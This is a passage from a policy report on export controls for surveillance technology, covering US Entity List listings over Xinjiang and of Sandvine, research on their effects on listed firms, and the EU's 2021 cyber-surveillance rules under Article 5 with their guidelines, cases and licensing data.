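There was also little public evidence that the research had contributed to repression. Reuters reported that an iFlytek subsidiary had signed a cooperation agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration, but found no evidence that iFlytek's American university partners had directly helped create the company's technology or that their work was intended for Xinjiang. MIT may have acted on principle, or to avoid legal risk and criticism from its students and staff. It gave no reason, so the case shows that lawful research can be lost after a listing, but not that the listing caused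 the loss.

Such decisions may not end indirect contact. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, has criticised Western universities for working with SAIRI, a Chinese research institute that partners with SenseTime, iFlytek and the Ministry of Public Security. One of its examples is AlphaTracker, a system involving MIT and Johns Hopkins University that can follow individuals in a crowd. Its developers published it as a tool for studying animal behaviour. A control on surveillance research would have to distinguish that purpose from policing, even though the methods overlap.

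### Human rights in later US rules

BIS continued to list organisations over Xinjiang and gradually wrote human rights into its general rules.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Nine more listings | Added the face-recognition company CloudWalk and a police forensic institute, among others |
| July 2020 | Eleven more listings | Added companies over forced labour and genetic analysis |
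| October 2020 | New licensing policy | Made human rights a consideration in reviewing almost all licence applications |
| July 2021 | Fourteen more listings | Added organisations over repression and surveillance in Xinjiang |
| March 2023 | Amended listing criteria | Named the protection of human rights as a foreign policy interest that can justify a listing |
| July 2024 | Proposed rule | Would have controlled some face-recognition systems and exports to foreign security services |

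Human rights cases remained a small part of a rapidly growing list. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counted at most 25 Chinese additions in any year before 2018, but 204 in 2020 and 308 in 2024. The two Xinjiang rounds in the table account for about a tenth of the 2020 total.

The October 2020 policy changed how BIS reviews exports of items it controls for "crime control" reasons, such as restraints and fingerprinting equipment. BIS had generally approved these exports unless the importing country's government had a record of violating human rights. Under the new policy, it would also consider civil disorder in the region and whether someone might use the particular item to abuse human rights. BIS also extended the human rights review to items controlled for nearly every other reason.

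This changed how officials judged licence applications but did not create new licence requirements. An American company usually needed no licence to sell an uncontrolled camera to an unlisted police department, so BIS had no application to review.

The March 2023 amendment had a similarly limited legal effect, because BIS had already treated human rights as a foreign policy interest in 2019 and the amendment wrote this into the regulation. The same rule added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the list. A year later BIS added Sandvine, a network equipment company, for enabling censorship and surveillance in Egypt.

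The July 2024 proposal would have gone further by adding new licence requirements, including one for face-recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance or scanning crowds. It excluded systems that unlock a phone or admit someone to a building. As with the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software, officials were trying to describe an abusive use through a product's design. A general-purpose model that could do both jobs would have been hard to classify.

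Another part of the proposal covered "foreign-security end users", roughly police forces, prisons and other bodies with powers to arrest, detain, monitor or search. Exporters would have needed a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to such bodies in China and certain other countries, even if BIS had not named the body. The proposal would also have restricted some support that Americans gave them, which could have included advice that involved no controlled item.

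BIS collected comments in the autumn of 2024 but had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The Trump administration does not appear to have revived it. Without such a rule, BIS depends largely on naming abusive buyers one at a time.

### Effects on the listed companies

Economists have measured what happens to Chinese companies after BIS lists them, but their studies combine listings made for all reasons. None examines the eight companies listed in October 2019 separately.

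Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, studied financial data from 2012 to 2024. They compared the change in each listed company's results with the change at similar companies that BIS had not yet listed or never listed. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the listing, provided that both groups' results would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

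The researchers estimated that a listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Listing did not significantly affect the solvency ratio, a measure of a company's ability to survive, so they concluded that listings shrink Chinese firms but do not, on average, put them out of business.

These effects are large, but the data are incomplete. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed organisations with Chinese addresses had enough financial data to study. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If they had, some of the apparent fall in revenue was only a transfer between related firms.

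The average is a poor guide to the largest companies listed over Xinjiang. Listed firms in the sample had about 640 employees on average before their listing, while Hikvision had more than 34,000. Hikvision did not shrink by half. Its annual reports show that revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 90 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the listing.

Evidence on research output is more divided. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), compares 182 listed firms in an international patent database with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when frequently cited patents were given more weight.

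The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After being listed, companies had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies. Firms that already held many patents lost less. Lost cooperation therefore seems to have contributed to the decline, but the study does not separate exchanges that the law prohibited from lawful ones that American partners abandoned out of caution. American companies with earlier Chinese collaborators also applied for fewer patents in the listed firms' technology fields.

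Two other studies suggest the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* examined companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List increased their patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity at publicly traded manufacturers was 16.58% higher in the year after they were added, partly because of government subsidies. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched firms on the list with firms that were not, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in either research spending or intensity.

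The samples may explain part of the disagreement. A study of mainland stock exchanges can include Hikvision and iFlytek but not SenseTime, which trades in Hong Kong, or Megvii and Yitu, which are privately held. Publicly traded companies may also find it easier to raise money for replacement technology. Research intensity is also hard to interpret because economists usually measure it as research spending divided by revenue. If a US listing cuts a company's revenue and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises even though it is doing no more research.

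Data on the eight companies' access to chips are scarce, but a more recent case suggests that a listing alone does not block all access to computing power. BIS listed the AI developer Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 over its alleged support for China's military, yet the company continued to release large models. Chinese developers could rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing the chips.

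BIS restricted that route in its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the new limits could delay Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing others from training on their models' answers. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, but they suggest that restricting access to computing matters more than listing the company.

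No study appears to have measured whether the 2019 listings reduced sales of surveillance systems or their use in Xinjiang. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the human rights case for the listings depends on such a reduction. A company's revenue could fall because it exported fewer consumer electronics, while its police contracts continued. A company cut off from American components could also switch to Chinese suppliers without any reduction in surveillance.

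Listings may make such questions harder to answer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) links China's growing secrecy about its supercomputers to earlier cases in which Chinese announcements led to American sanctions. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest computers, in 2022. The study's count of Chinese systems recovered in 2024, so the secrecy did not hide every system.

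American suppliers bear some of the cost. CEPA, a foreign policy research institute, cites a New York Federal Reserve analysis that found export controls had cut American companies' market value by $130 billion and reduced their profits, employment and bank lending. Albertson and colleagues, summarising the same line of research, note that affected American exporters stopped selling to Chinese customers in general, and that the Chinese companies found replacement suppliers in China and elsewhere.

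### The held-back listing of DeepSeek

The Entity List procedure lets officials list a company quickly or delay listing it. In June 2026 Reuters reported that during the previous year the interagency committee had approved listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, noted that the committee's approval normally leads to a listing.

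The case against DeepSeek concerned national security rather than human rights. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations.

*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, relayed more of the Reuters report. One source said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, which a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the longest gap in more than a decade.

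The DeepSeek listing does not appear to have progressed since. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the United States had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer in response to allegations that such companies had trained on the outputs of American models. BIS added seven companies to the list on 25 November, but all were in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). BIS listed them because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not state that any of them had done so.

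### China's objections

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang demanded that the United States withdraw the 2019 listings, which he said violated basic norms of international relations. He called the allegations of abuse "made-up pretexts" for interference and said that policies in Xinjiang were meant to eradicate extremism and terrorism. Contrary to the official description of the camps, Radio Free Asia found that the authorities held people there against their will and subjected them to political indoctrination.

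More recently, after the DeepSeek report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing the Entity List to contain Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The state-run newspaper also interviewed Hu Qimu, a professor who argued that listings speed up Chinese innovation. The research on patents and spending is too divided to support that as a general claim.

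The accusation that Washington uses the list for political ends is harder to dismiss. BIS announced the Xinjiang listings days before trade talks in 2019, and in 2026 the administration reportedly withheld listings that its committee had approved. The timing doesn't disprove the findings about Xinjiang, but it gives listed companies reason to think that their removal depends as much on diplomacy as on their conduct, which weakens their incentive to stop supplying the police.

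China has a comparable instrument, the "unreliable entity list". In April 2025 it added 11 American organisations to the list, barring them from trade with China and new investment there, but it later suspended the measures as part of a trade agreement. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported that the suspension would continue for two months from 10 November 2026. It therefore expires at about the same time as the American suspension of the rule on affiliates.

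## The EU's 2021 rules on cyber-surveillance exports

The Entity List restricts sales to organisations that American officials have named. The European Union took a different approach when it rewrote its dual-use export law in 2021. Under Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, a company that sells surveillance technology not on the EU's control list is expected to look into its customer's plans, and must tell the authorities if it learns that the customer intends to use the product for repression.

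Article 5 is a catch-all control that applies only to products not on the EU's control list, Annex I. Listed surveillance products, including those in the 2013 Wassenaar entries, need a licence however the customer plans to use them. In *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, the law firm Akin Gump describes the catch-all as one of the few areas where the EU controls exports that the United States does not.

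### The 2016 proposal and the compromise

The European Parliament's foreign affairs committee had asked for broader coverage in 2012. It called for closer monitoring of exports used for mass surveillance and for breaking into private conversations, and also of products for blocking websites and filtering search results, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026).

In September 2016, the European Commission proposed a new law with two ambitious parts. One was a European list of surveillance products that the EU could control without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree, starting with monitoring centres for intercepted communications and systems that store call records. The other was a catch-all control on any unlisted dual-use item, not just surveillance products, if the buyer was complicit in serious human rights violations and there was evidence that it had used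 similar items to commit them.

Parliament voted 571 to 29 in January 2018 to support a human rights control. It also wanted governments to publish what they licensed. Bernd Lange, a German member, told the chamber that hardly anyone knew which exports governments approved, and called for mandatory quarterly publication.

France and Germany were among eleven member states that backed European surveillance controls in early 2018, although they wanted changes to the proposal. A few months later, nine governments, including those of Sweden, Finland, Ireland and Britain, argued against controls that competitors outside the EU would not have to follow. Technology industry groups made the same argument. The Council, which represents the member states, left both the European list and the new catch-all out of its negotiating position in June 2019.

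The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 November 2020, and the regulation entered into force on 9 September 2021, according to European Sources Online. Parliament got its catch-all, but only for "cyber-surveillance items". The Commission's separate list became a procedure for publishing warnings about particular products, but only if every member state agrees. Parliament also got an annual public report instead of quarterly ones.

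### What counts as a cyber-surveillance item

Article 2(20) defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (Respectus, *EU – Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, 2024). The item must work with data from "information and telecommunication systems", which it can collect, extract, monitor or analyse. A product must meet every part of this definition, but any one of the four ways of handling data is enough.

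The regulation does not explain these terms. In October 2024, the Commission explained them in Recommendation 2024/2659, a set of non-binding guidelines for exporters. The Council approved the same text as *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024).

To count as **"specially designed"**, a product must have been developed and designed mainly for covert surveillance, but it can have other uses. For example, software that reconstructs a person's movements from phone network records and is marketed to intelligence agencies would meet the test even if a rescue service could use it to find missing hikers. The guidelines exclude products for billing, marketing, service quality, user satisfaction and network security, so a phone operator's billing program would not meet the test, even though police could learn a great deal from its records.

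Surveillance is **covert** when the people affected do not know about it and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. The guidelines extend this to some surveillance in public places. A passenger may see a station camera and assume it is there to prevent theft. If the operator uses the recordings to work out who attends a particular mosque, the surveillance can count as covert because the passenger had no reason to expect that use.

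**Natural persons.** The targets must be living human beings, so equipment for monitoring machines, buildings or industrial sites falls outside the definition.

**Information and telecommunication systems** process information electronically or carry it over a distance. The guidelines exclude ordinary video cameras because the cameras film the street and do not take data from such a system. Software that analyses the stored recordings does take data from one, so a complete system that combines cameras with artificial intelligence could meet the definition.

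The definition covers equipment used to watch people, but not equipment used only to silence them. The guidelines give the example of mobile phone jammers. A government can use a jammer to stop protesters communicating, but it is not a cyber-surveillance item because it collects no data.

### When an exporter needs a licence

Exporting an item that meets the definition requires a licence only if the export is connected with internal repression or with serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law, the law that protects people in armed conflict. The regulation sets out two ways for that connection to trigger the control and lets member states add a third.

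| Trigger | What it requires | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the national authority | The authority tells the exporter that the item is, or may be, intended for such a use | The exporter needs a licence |
| The exporter's own awareness | The exporter knows from its due diligence that the item is intended for such a use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
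| The exporter's suspicion, in some member states | The exporter has grounds for suspecting that the item is, or may be, intended for such a use | The exporter needs a licence |

Under the guidelines, awareness requires "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", and a theoretical risk is not enough. A Dutch company that sells phone-tracking software to a foreign interior ministry does not have to notify anyone merely because the ministry has a poor record. The company would have to give notice if the ministry's tender documents stated that officers would use the software to find the organisers of banned protests.

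A company could try to avoid such knowledge by asking no questions. The guidelines warn that awareness requires an exporter to have taken steps to assess the risk. Germany's export control office goes further in a leaflet that Human Rights Watch quotes, warning that deliberately ignoring an obvious indication may be "tantamount to awareness".

Interpretations differ on how far the law obliges companies to investigate. Article 5 refers to an exporter's "due diligence findings" but does not separately require the exporter to carry out due diligence. The guidelines treat this as a duty to screen transactions, but only "encourage" exporters to carry out the individual checks. Human Rights Watch concludes that the regulation does not compel companies to search for risks.

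The optional third trigger removes much of this difficulty, because suspicion is easier to establish than knowledge. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists nine member states that had adopted it by May 2026: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Part of Belgium had also done so, but Germany, France, Spain, Greece and the Netherlands had not. A company in Milan with suspicions about a customer must therefore apply for a licence, while a company in Munich with the same product, customer and suspicions can go ahead unless its suspicions become knowledge or the German authorities intervene.

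The guidelines take their definition of internal repression from the EU's rules on arms exports. The definition includes torture, summary executions, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of fundamental freedoms. A human rights violation can be serious because it is systematic or widespread, or because it severely affects the people involved. The guidelines note that unlawful surveillance can also violate freedom of expression, so censorship is relevant to how a customer uses a product. But the customer's use matters only if the product is a cyber-surveillance item.

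### Licence decisions and coordination between member states

After an exporter notifies the authority, officials decide whether to require a licence. Article 5 sets no deadline for that decision. If they require one, the exporter applies in the member state where it is established and provides information about the customer, the destination and the intended use.

The authority must then take "all relevant considerations" into account, including the EU's common position on arms exports. That position requires governments to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use military equipment for internal repression. Under the regulation's preamble, authorities should consider this risk "in particular" for surveillance products. Human Rights Watch regards a duty to consider this risk as too weak, because a government can consider a customer's record and still approve the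 sale.

The rest of Article 5 is meant to stop exporters from seeking out the most lenient member state. A government that imposes a licence requirement must normally tell the other member states and the Commission which products and customers it concerns, although it may withhold sensitive information. The other governments have 30 working days to review the case, and can ask for up to 30 more.

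If all 27 governments agree that the same kind of transaction should need a licence, the Commission publishes the product and, where appropriate, the destinations in the Official Journal, which gives exporters across the EU clear notice. The member states do not appear to have reached such an agreement so far. Because it must be unanimous, one government with a large surveillance industry can prevent it.

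Refusals have a weaker effect. If France refuses a licence and a company in Italy applies to make an essentially identical sale, the Italian authority must consult the French one. It can still approve the sale but has to notify the other governments and the Commission.

Under Article 9, a member state can also act alone to control unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights, even if they do not meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. Germany and Spain have used this power to control monitoring centres and systems that retain call data, both of which the Commission had wanted on a European list in 2016. Latvia lists software developed for intelligence services to secretly extract, destroy or change information. Under Article 10, other member states can require a licence for a product on one of these lists if they tell the exporter that its intended use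 raises concerns about security or human rights.

### What the guidelines cover

The guidelines discuss several technologies that might be cyber-surveillance items although they are not on the EU list.

Facial and emotion recognition do not qualify automatically, because companies also use them for tasks such as checking identity. They could qualify if they can monitor or analyse stored video images, but exporters must still examine whether the software was specially designed for covert surveillance. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found this unclear in October 2024. Many of the most worrying uses of face recognition rely on visible cameras, so it is hard to argue that the system's main purpose is covert. The guidelines' point about using recordings for an unexpected purpose may answer part of this objection, but it concerns what the operator does, while the exporter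 has to judge what the product was designed for.

The passage on location tracking is even less helpful. It describes how police use such tools to follow suspects and how companies use them to study shoppers' movements or follow employees who work off-site. It does not explain how an exporter should distinguish the two kinds of product, which leaves only the general test of main purpose.

Cameras for filming people in public places, including high-resolution ones, are outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the guidelines' examples of technology that might be covered, but the guidelines give cameras as an example of technology that is not covered.

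The regulation does not mention content filtering or moderation, although Parliament's committee had asked for controls on filtering in 2012. The closest it comes is a reference in its preamble to deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network and can identify a virus, a forbidden website or a message's author. SIPRI suggests that Article 5 could cover such technology as a component of a surveillance system. Equipment designed only to block forbidden pages would still not meet the regulation's definition, because its main purpose is not surveillance.

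The guidelines also list "red flags", unusual circumstances that suggest a product may be destined for misuse. Those concerning the product are:

- the seller markets it for covert surveillance
- someone has misused a similar item for repression or serious human rights violations
- someone has used it unlawfully to spy on a member state or an EU citizen
- the sale includes items that could help set up, customise or configure a system known for such misuse
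- the product or a similar one appears in a joint publication by the member states

Three more concern the customer, which may have obvious ties to a government with a record of repression, belong to armed forces or another armed group with such a record, or have exported surveillance products to countries where their use led to abuses.

Responding to a draft of the guidelines in 2023, businesses and other interested groups asked for case studies and concrete examples of products that might need a licence. SIPRI noted that the final version did not include them and proposed that officials, members of Parliament and campaigners write some together, using fictional cases if necessary. It also criticised the guidelines for relying on rules written for arms exports. Under those rules, an exporter must consider whether a foreign army respects the laws of war, but not whether a foreign police force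 needs a judge's approval to tap a phone.

Rights groups objected mainly to the exporter's role. Human Rights Watch pointed out that Article 5 relies on companies to report risks that could lose them a sale. Clearer examples would not solve this, because a company that understands the rule may still prefer not to know what its customer intends. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to require thorough human rights assessments and make companies publish the findings.

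### Advice, training and research visits

Researchers often transfer knowledge by giving advice, and Article 8 of the regulation has a separate rule for this kind of technical assistance. The regulation defines technical assistance to include instruction, training, consulting and passing on working knowledge or skills, by telephone or in person. The definition also covers assistance to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the EU, so it would include a European professor teaching a visiting researcher from Beijing.

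But Article 8 applies only to the uses named in Article 4(1): weapons of mass destruction and missiles capable of delivering them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally. Member states may extend the rule to assistance with unlisted items, and Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and the Flemish part of Belgium have done so, but only for the same uses. Neither Article 8 nor these extensions cover internal repression or human rights violations, so the human rights control on exports has no counterpart for assistance.

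Neither Article 5 nor Article 8 requires a licence for a French engineer to travel to a foreign police academy and teach officers how to identify protesters with software they already own, even if the engineer knows what the officers intend. National law can be stricter. Germany, for example, introduced licence requirements in 2015 for some technical assistance with telecommunications surveillance.

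Article 5 can still apply to knowledge that someone sends abroad. The regulation treats software and technology as items, and under the guidelines exporters should classify a product as goods, software or technology. "Export" includes emailing software or technology outside the EU, making it available there electronically and describing technology over the telephone. If the French engineer emailed the academy unpublished source code for a covert tracking program, the code could be a cyber-surveillance item. A design document is a harder case because it is unclear when information is "specially designed" to enable surveillance.

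The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. When a foreign doctoral student reads source code in a Paris laboratory, no export takes place. The student's supervisor could be providing technical assistance, but would need a licence only if that assistance were for one of the uses in Article 4(1).

The rule on technical assistance expressly exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research, but Article 5 does not. The omission probably makes little difference to open publication, since a researcher who posts a paper publicly seldom knows that a particular reader intends to use it for repression. It could matter more for a draft sent privately to a police institute.

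### Amnesty's three Chinese cases

Amnesty International's report *Out of Control*, published in September 2020 while the EU was negotiating the new regulation, showed what the older rules had allowed. It found that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance or biometric technology to Chinese public bodies without needing an export licence. Amnesty had not traced a particular abuse to any of the products, so it based its argument on the risk posed by the customers and the companies' failure to assess that risk. The three cases are a useful test of Article 5 because they involve different products and customers.

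The Swedish company Axis Communications supplied network cameras to Chinese police projects. Amnesty found it named as a recommended brand in official tender documents from 2012 to 2019. The new control would not apply to these sales, because the guidelines exclude cameras used to film public places. Sweden has adopted the stricter test of suspicion, but that test covers only products within the definition. The control might apply if one company sold the police a complete system, including software to identify the people recorded.

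Morpho, a French company that later became part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply face-recognition equipment to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau. This sale is the strongest case for a licence requirement. The customer was a police force, which raises the red flag about links to a government with a record of repression, and software that analyses stored images could be a cyber-surveillance item. The French authorities could have told Morpho it needed a licence if they believed the police might use the equipment for repression.

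Without such a notice, Morpho could have argued that the equipment was mainly for identifying criminal suspects rather than covert surveillance, and that it did not know of any intended abuse. France has not adopted the suspicion test, so doubts about the Shanghai police would not have been enough.

The Dutch company Noldus Information Technology sold software called FaceReader, which classifies facial expressions as emotions such as anger, sadness or surprise. According to Amnesty, Noldus's customers included Chinese law enforcement bodies and universities with links to the police, and the company also sold technology to at least two universities in Xinjiang. Noldus denied that FaceReader was a surveillance tool.

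Article 5 would probably not have covered FaceReader. Psychologists and market researchers use the software to study people who have agreed to take part, so covert surveillance does not appear to have been its main purpose. Red flags such as the customer's links with the police help an exporter judge how a product will be used, but they do not make a general research tool a cyber-surveillance item. The seller could therefore export the standard version to a university in Xinjiang without notifying the authorities, even if it had serious doubts about the research.

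A custom version could be different. If a police university had asked Noldus to adapt the software to assess people secretly through station cameras, the new version would have been designed for covert surveillance, and Noldus could have learned of the intended use from the request. But if Noldus had only trained the university's staff to use the standard version that way, it would have provided technical assistance, which needs no licence under the regulation when the purpose is repression.

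The cases would come out differently under the American Entity List. Once BIS has listed a police bureau or university for everything subject to the EAR, it does not matter whether a product was designed for surveillance. The Dutch government could partly close the gap by adding emotion-recognition software to a national list under Article 9. But it would then control a product with many harmless uses, which the words "specially designed" were meant to prevent.

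### Licences, refusals and missing data

Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, for 71 destinations. They issued 293 licences and 13 refusals, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2023 they issued 330 licences and 20 refusals. Refusals made up about 6% of decisions in 2023 and 4% in 2024.

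These figures mostly describe the ordinary control list, not Article 5. Of the 320 applications, 233 concerned telecommunications interception systems, 46 communication monitoring software and 18 intrusion software, all of which are on the list. That leaves 23 applications for all other products, listed or unlisted, if each application fell into only one category.

The Commission does not publish the number of notifications under Article 5 or how often authorities responded by requiring a licence. An expert group of officials from the Commission and member states decides case by case whether an unlisted product meets the definition, but the annual report does not describe these decisions. SIPRI wrote in 2024 that exporters and authorities had made limited use of the new control, probably because companies did not understand how to apply it. The 2024 figures do not suggest a large increase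 in its use.

A low number of applications could also mean that the rule works as a deterrent, with companies turning down suspicious customers without notifying anyone. The published data don't show whether companies are doing this or ignoring the rule.

The figures are also incomplete. Human Rights Watch found that only 14 member states had supplied surveillance data for 2022 and for 2023. The Swedish authority told the group that it withheld some information from the Commission for secrecy reasons.

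Human Rights Watch tried to fill the gaps by requesting records from all 27 member states. Seven supplied them, and eight replied that they had reported no surveillance exports. The others, including France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, refused or did not answer. The records show that Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, the governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda have both used surveillance technology against critics.

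Both exports involved listed products, so neither depended on Article 5. The governments could have refused them but chose not to. Poland told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the sale to Rwanda and found no risk of human rights violations. A broader definition of cyber-surveillance would require the same officials to review more exports, but it would not prevent exports like these.

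The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that bypass a phone's security and copy its messages, photos and location records. The Swedish authority said such tools may fall outside the surveillance rules because the guidelines exclude forensic products not specially designed for covert surveillance. When police seize a phone and copy its contents, the owner usually knows they have it. Human Rights Watch calls this exclusion a loophole and cites MSAB's exports to India, though it found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used the company's products to suppress dissent.

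The Commission's reporting method makes such cases hard to find. Under separate guidelines from January 2024, member states report the types of surveillance product in one table and the destinations in another. A reader can learn that a member state received applications to export interception systems and intrusion software, and that the destinations included Rwanda and Norway, but not which product was meant for which destination.

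The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that so few companies exported these products that more detailed figures might identify them. This could happen in a country with only one or two exporters. But the regulation requires public information on products, destinations and decisions, and the records that Human Rights Watch obtained contained no company names. The Commission also stressed that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, so outsiders depend on national governments for an explanation.

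### The 2026 evaluation

The regulation required the Commission to evaluate Article 5 after 10 September 2024, but the Commission does not appear to have published a separate evaluation. In June 2026 it launched a review of the whole regulation and announced a public consultation for July (European Commission, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). The review must examine whether the regulation has achieved its objectives, according to a notice from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

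Human Rights Watch has asked the Commission to use the review to require stronger due diligence and to publish the exporter, customer, destination, value and decision for each application. The Commission has until September 2028 to complete the review. Any change to the definition or to the rule on technical assistance would then need a new legislative proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states, which took more than four years last time.

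## The US listing of Sandvine for enabling censorship

The EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item excludes equipment that only blocks communication, and the American control list has no entry for website blocking. In February 2024 BIS instead added Sandvine, a Canadian network equipment company, to the Entity List, partly because the Egyptian government was using the company's products to block news websites. BIS removed Sandvine eight months later, after the company had replaced its board and promised to leave dozens of countries. This is the surveillance precedent closest to content moderation, because BIS objected to filtering as well as spying.

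### What deep packet inspection does

Data crosses the internet in small units called packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload, which holds a piece of the message. An ordinary router reads the header and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection equipment also examines the payload. According to SecurityWeek, it looks for known patterns and signatures in the traffic and can then block or reroute packets.

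The equipment uses these patterns to distinguish a video call from an email or to detect a virus. Encryption now hides the text of most web pages, but the site's name often remains visible when a connection opens, which is enough to block the site. The network's operator writes the rules for handling each kind of traffic.

| Operation | Ordinary use | Repressive use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Stop video from crowding out other traffic | Make a messaging app unusable during a protest |
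| Block | Stop spam and viruses | Cut off a news site |
| Redirect | Send a customer with an unpaid bill to a payment page | Send a dissident to a page that installs spyware |
| Record | Plan network capacity | Find out who reads an opposition site |

Sellers can leave some of these functions out. Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks (2026), told the digital rights group Access Now that customers need a separate product licence for blocking and for redirection. But an internet provider in a democracy may also want to block viruses, so the presence of a blocking function is weak evidence of how a customer will use it.

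### The finding on Egypt

The listing took effect on 27 February 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found in *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) that Sandvine supplied deep packet inspection technology to the Egyptian government, which used it for "mass web-monitoring and censorship" to block news and target political actors and human rights activists. BIS listed Sandvine under section 744.11 of the EAR, which sets out the Entity List's general test.

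BIS listed Sandvine at addresses in Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The licence requirement was as broad as in the Xinjiang listings, with the same presumption of denial.

The rule listed no Egyptian agency and left Sandvine free to sell to Egypt. BIS was pressuring the seller to change whom it sold to. According to Bloomberg's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024), the listing cut Sandvine off from crucial American components and made it harder for the company to win new clients.

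BIS based its published finding on Egypt alone, but other Sandvine customers had also drawn criticism. In 2020 Bloomberg reported the company's deals with governments including those of Belarus, Eritrea and Uzbekistan, and found that more than a dozen countries had used its equipment for censorship.

### What Sandvine promised

Sandvine announced its reforms in September 2024, after consulting the Commerce and State Departments. The statement, which AppLogic Networks still publishes, acknowledges that customers had misused the company's products and that its response had been insufficient. Sandvine undertook to:

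- leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic, and others where it considered the threat to digital rights too high
- stop serving Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025, and other Egyptian customers by the end of that year
- set up a human rights subcommittee of the board, with an outside adviser, and a business ethics committee to review sales
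- give 1% of future profits to organisations that protect internet freedom and remedy abuses

Sandvine had already left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. It had new owners and a new board, and its chief executive was stepping down.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced Sandvine's removal from the Entity List on 21 October 2024, and it took effect two days later through BIS's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). In BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, called the removal a clear example of how the list could "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights". The two departments promised to monitor the company closely.

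There is good evidence that the listing caused the reforms. Sandvine had kept its Egyptian government customers for years after Bloomberg's investigation, but announced its withdrawal within seven months of the listing. When it sought creditor protection in an Ontario court in late 2024, it attributed its financial difficulties to business disruption caused by the listing. Its lenders also had a strong reason to get it off the list, because they had taken over the company from Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, and agreed to lend it another $45 million.

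Sandvine was also unusually vulnerable to a listing. It relied on American components, and it could keep a business in democratic countries if it left the rest. Hikvision's revenue kept growing after its own listing. Its huge home market included the Chinese police, so dropping its abusive customers would have cost it far more.

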